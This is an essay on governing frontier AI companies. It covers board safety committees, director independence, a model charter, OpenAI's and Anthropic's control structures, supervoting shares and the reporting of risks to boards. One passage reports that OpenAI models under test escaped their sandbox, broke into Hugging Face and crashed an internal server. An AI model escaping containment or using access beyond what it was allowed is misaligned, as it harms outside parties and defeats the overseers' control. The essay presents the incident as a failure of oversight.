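A board committee that oversees both risk and strategy hears about the dangers of a plan while directors can still change it. But the same few people must then both promote the company's growth and restrain it, and growth usually has more advocates in meetings.

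### A separate committee or the audit committee

The audit committee is the easier choice. It already deals with internal and external auditors, and federal law gives it powers that other committees lack. It can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense, and its members may not accept consulting fees from the company. Extending the committee's work to cover safety is probably enough for a business that only uses other companies' AI.

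A company that builds powerful AI systems would ask too much of its audit committee if it also made that committee responsible for overseeing safety. Fintool's *Roger Ferguson* records that Alphabet's audit committee met 11 times in 2024, when its responsibilities included financial reporting, auditors, deals with insiders, legal compliance, privacy and security. Directors usually join such a committee because they understand accounts. Boeing relied on its audit committee to oversee safety before the 737 MAX crashes, and the committee allegedly gave little attention to aircraft safety.

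Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight* argues for a separate risk committee, drawing on its author's experience at one company. Managers there had been slow to respond to the prospect of tougher enforcement, but a standalone risk committee quickly saw the danger and helped set priorities, partly because it did not have to divide its time between risk and finance. The article also warns that too many committees create overlap and overstretch directors. Both points are plausible, though they rest on one practitioner's experience.

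When two committees' duties overlap, each may assume that the other has dealt with a warning. Under Alphabet's *Audit Committee* charter, that committee still reviews the company's major risk exposures, which could include most of the new committee's work. A board can reduce this risk by writing down which committee handles what and by putting one director on both. Roger Ferguson, who chaired Alphabet's audit committee in 2024, also chairs the new committee.

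A frontier AI company should have a separate safety committee, since safety is enough work to occupy several directors. The committee still needs to report regularly to the full board, or the other directors may start to see safety as somebody else's job.

### How many members

Stock exchanges generally require at least three directors on an audit committee, and three is a workable minimum for a safety committee too. Three people can meet at short notice, which matters after an accident. But if one member is ill or has a conflict of interest, only two remain, and a confident chair may in effect decide alone.

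A committee of five can cover more kinds of expertise and keep working when a member is absent. On a board of ten, though, five is half the directors, and some of them will also oversee accounts or pay. A committee of four can work well if it has to approve a release, because a tied vote then blocks the release.

### What independence should exclude

The standard tests of independence focus on recent employment and payments. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director is not independent if the company has employed them in the past three years or has paid them more than $120,000 in any 12 months of that period, apart from directors' fees. The rules also exclude close relatives of executives, and people who run or control a business that has large dealings with the company.

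Someone can pass those tests and still find it hard to oppose the chief executive. W. J. Rankin, a director in the Blue Bell listeria case, had worked for the ice-cream maker for 28 years and become its finance chief under the family that ran it. The family had also led a fundraising effort for a local college, which named a building after him. He would have passed Nasdaq's employment test three years after retiring, but the Delaware Supreme Court doubted that he could decide impartially whether the company should sue the chief executive, a member of that family.

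Pay also ties committee members to the company's profits, though less obviously. Large American companies usually pay directors partly in shares, so a member of the safety committee gains when a profitable launch raises the share price. The board could pay for committee work in cash instead. This would give up some of the usual link between directors' and shareholders' interests, but that link is part of what creates the conflict of interest on this committee.

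Strict independence requirements make it harder to find committee members with expertise, because many people who understand frontier AI have worked for the companies that build it, advise them or own shares in them. Requiring a five-year gap since employment and no current consulting work would exclude people with the closest ties without ruling out everyone who knows the subject. The board can hire other experts as non-voting advisers.

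### What members need to know

In 2012, when a trading group in London lost JPMorgan Chase about $6 billion, none of the three members of the board's risk committee had managed risk at a bank. One ran a museum, another ran the industrial company Honeywell, and the third was an investor who had not worked on Wall Street for more than 25 years. The Federal Reserve now requires a large bank's risk committee to include at least one person who has managed risk at a large, complex financial firm.

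Directors who know the business can also be more willing to take risks. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 crisis and did worse during it. Those experts may have understood the risks and judged them worthwhile for shareholders, as the directors in the $2 billion launch could. For an AI company, this suggests that a successful AI entrepreneur is not an adequate substitute for a safety specialist.

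The committee needs at least two kinds of knowledge. One member should be able to review a test of a model's dangerous capabilities and see what the testers failed to try. Another should have managed safety in an industry such as aviation, chemicals or nuclear power, and therefore know how a company gradually comes to accept faults. If only one member has technical knowledge, the others cannot tell when that person is wrong.

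Boeing's settlement reserved board seats for people with relevant technical or safety experience, but Alphabet drew its committee mainly from finance. Ferguson was vice-chair of the Federal Reserve. Martin Chávez, who also has a doctorate in medical computing, was finance chief at Goldman Sachs, and Robin Washington was finance chief at the drug maker Gilead. They are well qualified to oversee compliance, but a committee on AI safety would also need people with relevant technical or safety experience.

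### Advisers, money and meetings

Unlike an audit committee, a safety committee has no automatic legal right to spend the company's money on its own advisers. The board must grant that right, ideally in the committee's charter. Otherwise the committee may have to ask the chief executive for money to investigate a project that the chief executive is responsible for.

The committee mainly needs a small staff, outside specialists and the right to commission tests that executives have not proposed. A budget of $5 million a year would be 0.25% of the $2 billion profit from the launch. The specialists also need to use the model and talk to the engineers, so the charter should guarantee that access. Executives may object that wider access increases the risk of leaks. They can reasonably insist on secure premises and background checks, but they should not be able to choose the specialists.

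The Federal Reserve requires large banks' risk committees to meet at least quarterly. That is not often enough for a company that releases or upgrades powerful models several times a year. Boeing's safety committee met about nine times a year after the company's reforms. Six to ten regular meetings a year would be reasonable for a frontier AI company, with extra meetings before major releases and after serious incidents.

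Frequent meetings alone are weak evidence of good oversight. Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before, and the bank collapsed in March 2023. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022.

### Whether it should advise, approve or stop

Delaware law lets a board delegate nearly all its powers to a committee, with exceptions such as approving mergers that need a shareholder vote and changing the company's bylaws. The board can therefore give a safety committee binding authority over releases. The options for doing so differ most in what happens to a release if the committee doesn't act.

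A safety committee that can only advise rarely delays anything, and managers may speak more freely to people who cannot block their work. But executives can ignore its advice and go ahead. Requiring them to reply in writing to each recommendation would make this more awkward but would not prevent it.

If a release needs the committee's approval, executives must produce convincing evidence of safety in time or delay the launch. But a committee that has to approve every minor update will soon do so without much scrutiny. Directors who have approved a release also have a reason to defend it, and executives can tell themselves that the board is now responsible. To keep executives responsible, the committee should require a named executive to certify in writing, before the vote, that the product meets the standard.

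A board can give its safety committee the power to stop work. Work then continues unless the committee intervenes, so the committee can leave routine decisions alone and still halt a release, a training run or a product already in use. The weakness is that directors must learn of a danger early enough to act and then confront executives, often just after the company has announced a release date.

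It makes sense to require the committee's approval for the few decisions that could have the worst results, and to give it the power to stop any others. A frontier AI company can identify the decisions that need approval using its safety framework, the published policy that sets out which model capabilities count as dangerous and what safeguards they require.

Either power is weak if the full board can easily take it back. Under Meta's risk and strategy charter, the board may take any action the committee could take, except where the charter gives the committee sole authority. Such clauses are useful when a committee cannot act in time. For safety decisions, though, the board should state who may reverse the committee and require reasons for any reversal.

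### Whether committees reduce harm

Most of the statistical evidence comes from banks, which have had risk committees for longer and whose losses are easier to measure. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the strength of risk management at just over 70 of the largest listed American bank groups, based on the rank and pay of the chief risk officer, the experience of the board's risk committee and how often the committee met. Banks that scored higher before the 2007–2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. The pattern also held over the longer period from 1995 to 2010.

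A committee's strength seems to matter more than its existence. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) found that setting up a risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that this is not a failure, because the committee helps the bank take the amount of risk that suits its shareholders, which may be more or less than before. If they are right, a safety committee modelled on a bank's risk committee may serve shareholders well and still leave the public exposed to harm.

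There is better evidence for a direct reporting line to the board. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks performed better in the crisis if their chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive. None of these studies assigned committees or reporting lines at random, so cautious banks may simply have chosen both stronger risk managers and safer loans.

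*The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) examined breaches reported from 2005 to 2014. Companies with a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year. Recently formed committees accounted for the difference, which faded as committees became established. The new committees are unlikely to have caused the breaches. Companies probably set them up because they were already attractive targets, and a committee may also help a company find and report breaches it would have missed.

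Evidence on physical harm is thinner still. *Is Environmental Governance Substantive or Symbolic?* (Rodrigue, Magnan and Cho, 2013) found little sign that environmental committees and similar arrangements improved the environmental record of companies in polluting industries. BP had a board committee for safety, ethics and the environment when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 workers. Massey Energy also had a board safety committee before its mine explosion that year. But these cases can't show how often such committees work, because an explosion that a committee prevented would have left no public record.

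Researchers will not be able to tell whether safety committees reduce the risk of disaster at frontier AI companies by counting disasters. Suppose a company without a committee has a 1% chance of disaster each year, and a committee halves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 4,700 years of records from companies with a committee and as many from companies without one. Six companies would take more than 1,500 years to produce those records. A board therefore has to design its committee largely by reasoning about how accidents happen, with some help from the banking studies.

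### A model charter

The following clauses would suit a frontier AI company. A company with less dangerous products could drop the approval clause and rely on the power to stop.

1. *The committee oversees how well the company prevents, finds and repairs harm from its products and operations, including harm to people who are not its customers.* The mention of outsiders matters because a general reference to risk usually means risk to the company.

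2. *It has three to five members. None has worked for or advised the company in the past five years, or has close personal or business ties to its executives. The company pays them for committee work in cash.* This goes further than the stock-exchange tests, which look back three years and do not cover friendship.

3. *At least one member has technical knowledge of advanced AI, and at least one other has managed safety in a hazardous industry.* Requiring two people prevents the board from counting a single expert twice.

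4. *The teams that run safety controls, the internal audit team and the external auditor report directly to the committee and meet it without other executives present.* The accord already provides for these reports. The private meetings let people raise doubts that they would keep to themselves in front of the chief executive.

5. *The committee sets its own budget within a yearly limit fixed by the board, chooses its advisers and may commission any test. Executives give those advisers the access they need.* The limit keeps spending under control without letting executives veto a particular inquiry. In an emergency the committee can ask the board for more.

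6. *It meets at least six times a year, before each decision under clause 7, and within 24 hours of a serious incident.* The company should define a serious incident in advance, so that nobody has to argue about the word during one.

7. *The company may not release a model that reaches a danger threshold in its safety framework, or use it widely inside the company, until an executive certifies that the required safeguards work and a majority of the committee approves. A tie is a refusal.* The clause covers internal use because a model can break into other systems before any customer has it.

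8. *The committee may halt any release, training run or product, and executives must obey at once.* They can appeal afterwards. If the appeal came first, the danger would continue while the board argued.

9. *Only a majority of all the independent directors may reverse the committee. They record their reasons and send them to the external auditor.* The board keeps the final say, but the chief executive has no vote on the appeal, and someone outside the company learns that it took place.

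10. *The committee keeps a list of unresolved safety problems, each with a responsible executive and a deadline, and reports overdue ones to the full board.* When Boeing's efforts to stop "stamping" brought no improvement, a deadline would have forced the directors either to demand a different remedy or to accept openly that the problem would continue.

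## Protecting the board from investors and founders

A safety committee can refuse to approve a release, but the people who elect the board can replace the committee's members. At most Delaware companies, whoever holds a majority of the votes can remove a director at any time without giving a reason. If a committee held back the $2 billion launch, shareholders who wanted the profit could replace enough directors to change the committee and have the launch approved within weeks. Shareholders seldom need to do this, because a director who expects to be removed may approve the release first.

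Whether a board can discipline the chief executive depends on who has the power to elect directors. In a controlled company, one shareholder or group has most of the votes for directors, and that shareholder is often the chief executive. The board can still vote to dismiss a chief executive who has this control, but the chief executive can then replace the board.

Frontier AI companies have dealt with this problem in different ways. A nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's. At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, founders hold shares with extra votes.

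| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses most directors | OpenAI's nonprofit | An independent trust | Mark Zuckerberg |
| Who can override that choice | Other shareholders, by a two-thirds vote and only a few directors a year | The founders and employees together | Nobody, while Zuckerberg keeps most of the votes |
| Who supervises the people who choose | Two state attorneys general | Mainly the trustees themselves | Nobody |

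### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work better than people, benefits all of humanity. In October 2025 it moved its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have challenged the change, so they were able to demand commitments in return for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) contain nearly the same terms. These ones matter most for safety:

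- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests or any other interest.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. A contract must also give it an approval right over what the company does about safety and security.
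- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors had to be people who did not sit on the company's board. One of them is the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors receive.

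Under the mission-only rule, directors deciding on the $2 billion launch would have to ignore the owners' expected gain. They could still take money into account indirectly, by arguing that the mission needs the revenue or that a delay would help a less careful rival. The committee's power to halt a release that meets the thresholds is useful because a company writes its thresholds in advance, and they may omit a danger nobody foresaw.

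Investors keep some power over OpenAI's directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had opposed the company's original plan, shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit received 26% of the shares, so if every share carries one vote, the others would need about 90% of the remaining votes to remove a director it supports. The nonprofit would then choose the replacements, so investors could punish a few directors but could not install their own.

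A more serious weakness is that most directors sit on both boards. If the company's board neglected safety, the nonprofit's directors would largely have to dismiss themselves. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, who thinks the agreements offer more protection than OpenAI's earlier proposals. But she says of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

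The nonprofit has a financial interest too. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed. The committee might not act on that reason, but outsiders would struggle to tell if it did.

OpenAI can also change some of these protections without the consent of the attorneys general. The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, and must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control. The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto in either case, though a court case could follow. The two sides can also agree in writing to end the memorandum.

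### The critics' review and OpenAI's response

In September 2026, lawyers from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, assessed OpenAI's record on 20 commitments for Not For Private Gain (2026). They found that OpenAI had kept five and presumed it had kept eight more, mostly because they saw no sign of a breach. They rated it partly compliant with one and "potentially noncompliant" with three, and reached no conclusion on the other three.

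The best evidence in OpenAI's favour came from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, that it had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. The committee therefore uses its power at least occasionally, although the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. Requesting a delay also takes less independence than blocking the release of a finished product.

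The reviewers' main evidence against OpenAI was a hack by its own models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their confined environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. The company resumed its tests on 7 July, three days after agents crashed an internal server, and later took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack.

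The review treats this as a possible breach of the mission-only rule. A breach is hard to establish from the incident alone, because staff who cared only about the mission could have misjudged the danger in the same way. The reviewers also did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

Their criticism of the committee's resources is more persuasive. Its members are part-time directors, and the reviewers found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help them oversee the company. Without such staff, the committee must rely on the company's employees for information. The nonprofit also had not appointed a chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation.

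The reviewers also doubted some directors' independence. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards in July. Both banks are substantial OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires a majority of independent directors but lets the company's board decide who counts as independent. A director whose bank buys OpenAI's products may not want an unsafe one released, but the tie makes it more awkward to quarrel publicly with OpenAI's management.

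OpenAI had already said in August that the committee would oversee its investigation of the hack. It had also promised new safeguards and an updated safety framework, and slowed some training in the meantime. In September it filled the clearest gap in the review, the missing second director. Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI under human control, joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, so the nonprofit appears to have met the October deadline.

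Christiano had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust and probably already believes the danger is real. On joining, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. The appointment does less to address the staff shortage. The reviewers asked OpenAI to disclose in its first annual report on the mission the committee's funding, its staff and each use of its powers.

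### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of shares, three of which carry votes but no right to profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but no more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
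| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

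Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to help directors balance profit against the public interest. It has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes how Anthropic phased in the trust's power to choose directors, from one out of five to a majority. The trust now chooses four of the seven directors. The trustees do not manage the company or set its strategy, so they can influence a release mainly by choosing directors who will examine it properly.

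Anthropic's trust has the legal right to choose a majority of the company's board, but it has not always filled its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in early October that one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May. For about five months, the trust therefore had no majority. The board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break most ties. He could not do so where he had a conflict of interest, which would presumably include a vote on his own dismissal, but three votes out of six would not have been enough to dismiss him.

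The founders' single Class F share gives them control over most other shareholder votes. Issuing new shares cannot dilute that control, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). If the founders cannot reach a majority on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share expires once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

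Anthropic's founders needed an unusual share, the Class F share, to keep a majority of the vote because they own little of the company. By Lichtenberg's figures, they have about 10% between them, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding. If their shares carried ten votes each, as some founders' shares do elsewhere, those gifts would reduce their combined vote from about 53% to 17%. The Class F share keeps it at 50.1% or more. The gifts should also weaken the founders' personal motive to take risks for profit, though each founder would still keep shares worth roughly $4 billion at the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion.

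### How Anthropic's trust can be overruled

Critics have long doubted that the trust could defy the company's owners. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. In June 2026 Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, wrote that a large majority of investors could still end the trust and remove its directors.

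Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees' Class E shares exist for votes on specified protections, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Public investors cannot outvote the founders on general matters. This arrangement protects the trust well against a fund that wants faster growth, but less well against the founders and employees whose work its directors are supposed to judge.

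It is hard to predict which side employees would take. Many joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and they know more than outsiders about what its models can do. But they also own shares and may be loyal to the founders. Even without formal votes, employees can decide the outcome. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Giving employees a vote might make such a revolt more orderly, but it could also make one easier.

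Anthropic has planned for the founders' departure. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, when the Class F share expires, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, with one group elected each year. Shareholders would then normally need two years to replace a majority of the board through elections. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would probably become the strongest force in the company.

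### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. Such companies don't need an independent nominating committee, and KSL reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She is the company's president, chairs the board and is the chief executive's sister. The trust still elects its own directors, but an executive now helps find the people who will supervise executives.

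Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members in October, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The trust had elected both. Narasimhan is a doctor who runs the drug maker Novartis, and the drug industry has long experience of testing dangerous products before sale. Liddell was finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors before he worked in the Trump White House. Neither is a specialist in advanced AI. A workable committee also needs at least three members.

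The committee's authority over releases is unclear. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Anthropic has done more than OpenAI to separate the people who choose directors from the people who profit, but OpenAI has given its committee much clearer powers. A company could do both by having a disinterested body elect the members of a committee that can stop a release.

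Disinterested trustees still need to know what to look for in a director. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. The four trustees in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be tolerable, since their main task is to choose directors, but they would need independent technical advice to choose a good safety committee.

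### Supervoting shares at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Most founders who want to keep control use supervoting shares, which carry more votes than the shares the public can buy. Ten votes per share is common. If everyone else has one vote per share, a founder who owns just over 9% of the company in ten-vote shares has a majority of the votes and can choose all the directors.

Meta's and Alphabet's supervoting shares have ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chair, has about 60% of its votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Alphabet's public investors can buy shares with one vote or none, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long had just over half the votes together. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not one of the founders, so the board can dismiss him as long as Page and Brin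 agree. SpaceX has two classes of shares, which give Elon Musk, its founder and chief executive, far more voting power than an ordinary investor.

The argument for supervoting shares is that they let a founder accept lower profits without losing control of the company. Twitter's board had no such protection when Musk offered to buy the company in 2022. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the price was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run it. A founder with most of the votes could have rejected the offer, and could also hold back a dangerous product for a year despite investors' complaints.

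But the protection works equally well for a founder who wants to release it. Zuckerberg's fellow directors can advise him, outvote him and legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he can then replace them. Shareholders have little influence either. A proposal like the one in 2024 to write AI oversight into an Alphabet committee's charter could not pass without votes from at least one of the founders. Meta's shareholders never proved that its directors had overpaid the FTC to spare Zuckerberg, but one would expect that kind of favour from directors who need his votes to keep their seats.

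A founder's good intentions are also hard to enforce. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but ABC News points out that the words were not legally binding. Supervoting shares preserve safety-minded founders' power even if they change their views, leave, or face a rival they badly want to beat.

These arrangements are nonetheless spreading. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with more than one class beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures do not show that founder control raised returns, because investors may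 have accepted weaker voting rights only at the most promising companies. They also do not measure harm to outsiders.

### Whether mission guardians backfire

Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, make the most direct case against OpenAI's arrangement. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, summarises their paper on "mission guardians", people who can override investors for the sake of a company's purpose. They count only three businesses that have ever had such guardians: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

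When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own members and could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced it would not renew the licence of the company selling Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Seven American states sold pension-fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion altogether, and Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth in six months. In 2022 Unilever went against the board's wishes and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later split off its whole ice-cream business.

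Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians hurt investors and their own cause. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where most of the directors who fired Altman lost their seats and several safety researchers later left. Fried thinks OpenAI's current guardians are no more constrained than those of 2023, and that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms if they make it harder to sell shares to the public.

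Three companies are too few to show that guardians usually fail. The cost to Unilever is also uncertain, because the company warned investors about rising costs in July 2021 and made an unpopular bid for another business in January 2022. In both failures, the guardians lost because others could bypass them. Unilever controlled the rights it gave away, and OpenAI's staff could move to Microsoft. One could reasonably conclude that guardians need more power and better preparation, rather than tighter limits.

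Fried prefers Anthropic's design because investors could remove guardians who went too far, so the guardians would moderate their demands. This is a sensible way to protect investors from a board that acts on a whim, but guardians who gave way whenever investors strongly objected would approve the $2 billion launch. Fried's argument also predates the October filing and assumes that investors can remove guardians, a power that now seems to depend mainly on founders and employees.

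Guardians also slow ordinary decisions, because managers must persuade an additional group of people before they act. Fried describes this as throwing sand in the gears. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both left senior posts at OpenAI to start AI companies, and neither gave the new company guardians. They may have thought the delay would do too much harm, or their investors may have refused to accept it.

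### Who holds the guardians to account

Anyone with the power to protect a board can also misuse that power or fail to use it. OpenAI's nonprofit directors have the strongest outside supervision. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general can meet senior company executives every quarter and members of the nonprofit's strategy committee twice a year. The office can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major changes, and it can go to court without owning shares.

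But attorneys general have many other duties and usually learn of a problem after it has happened. They are also elected politicians who care about local jobs, which gives them some reason to be lenient with a large employer that might leave the state. California's memorandum begins by praising the thousands of jobs OpenAI provides there, and its first commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state.

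Anthropic's trustees answer mainly to one another, because they serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic has said that the company and groups of long-standing shareholders with large enough holdings can enforce the trust's terms, but customers and the public cannot. The trustees have no shares, so they neither gain from a reckless launch nor lose money if they choose poor directors. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", whom the founders initially helped to select.

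Even a diligent supervisor would struggle to prove that guardians had failed, because public benefit is much harder to measure than profit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Until then, the best sign is whether the guardians do routine work such as filling vacant seats, hiring their own advisers and asking questions that delay a release.

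### Protecting only the safety committee

A founder who won't give up control of the board could still give up a few seats. Delaware law lets a company's charter create a class of shares that elects particular directors, and only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's trust relies on this kind of share. Meta or SpaceX could issue such shares to an independent trust, which would elect three directors to form the safety committee. The founder would keep a majority of the board but could not replace the committee for blocking a release.

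This would ensure that at least one group of directors could refuse a release without risking their seats, although the founder still could not be dismissed. For the refusal to hold, the charter would also have to stop the rest of the board from dissolving the committee or reversing its decisions by an ordinary vote.

The trust's terms should deal with the weaknesses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Trustees and committee members should have no stake in the company. If the trustees leave a board seat empty for more than 60 days, an outside body such as a university or a professional association should fill it. The chief executive should have no casting vote on safety. The company should publish the trust agreement and name an outsider who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties.

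Investors will reasonably want a remedy against trustees who block every product. The charter could let a two-thirds majority of shareholders, not counting the founder, replace them after a year's notice. Investors could then remove unreasonable trustees, but not in time to overturn their decision on any particular launch. OpenAI's limit on how many directors shareholders may remove in a year works in much the same way.

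## Getting reliable safety information to the board

A safety committee that no founder or investor can dismiss will still approve a dangerous release if nobody tells its members about the danger. Directors learn most of what they know about the company from executives, who rely on their staff. Before the 737 MAX crashes, employees' safety complaints never reached Boeing's board.

### How bad news gets lost

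An engineer who finds a fault usually reports it to a manager, who decides whether to pass it on. The manager may be responsible for the deadline that the fault threatens, may hope to fix it before anyone asks, or may not see why it matters. Even people with nothing to lose hold back bad news. In experiments that the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published in 1970, volunteers passed on good news more readily than bad, although they had caused neither.

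Small losses at each step of a reporting chain add up. If a serious warning must pass through four people to reach the directors, and each of them passes on four out of five, only 41% of such warnings will arrive. A separate route that carries half of all warnings straight to the directors would raise the share to about 70%. The gain is smaller if the same fear silences people on both routes, so the routes should run through people with different bosses.

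Warnings can also get weakened or dropped before they reach senior decision-makers. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them after NASA staff objected, and the senior officials who approved the launch never heard about the original advice. All seven astronauts died. Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Anyone who had asked both groups would have noticed the difference.

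Directors particularly need to hear about safety risks that executives have decided to accept. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed OpenAI's top executives about security months before the company's models broke into outside systems. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. They already knew about the risk and had decided to accept it, so better communication between staff and executives would not have helped. It is unclear whether any director heard about this exchange.

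### The three lines

Banks try to prevent such losses by dividing risk management among three groups, or "lines". In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett explained how AI companies could do the same.

| Group | Its work at an AI company | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Teams running safeguards | Test models, filter dangerous requests, watch what AI agents do | Their managers are also responsible for the release date |
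| Risk function | Sets limits, challenges the teams' results and adds up risks across the company | It answers to an executive who wants the release |
| Internal audit | Checks samples of the other groups' work to see whether the safeguards really operate | It lacks technical skill, or finds the problem too late |

Schuett argues that the three lines of defence model would expose risks nobody is managing and give directors a source of information besides management. But British banks had all three groups before the 2008 crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the arrangement had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security", partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making the money. An AI company that sets up the three groups without giving risk and audit staff that status can expect the same result.

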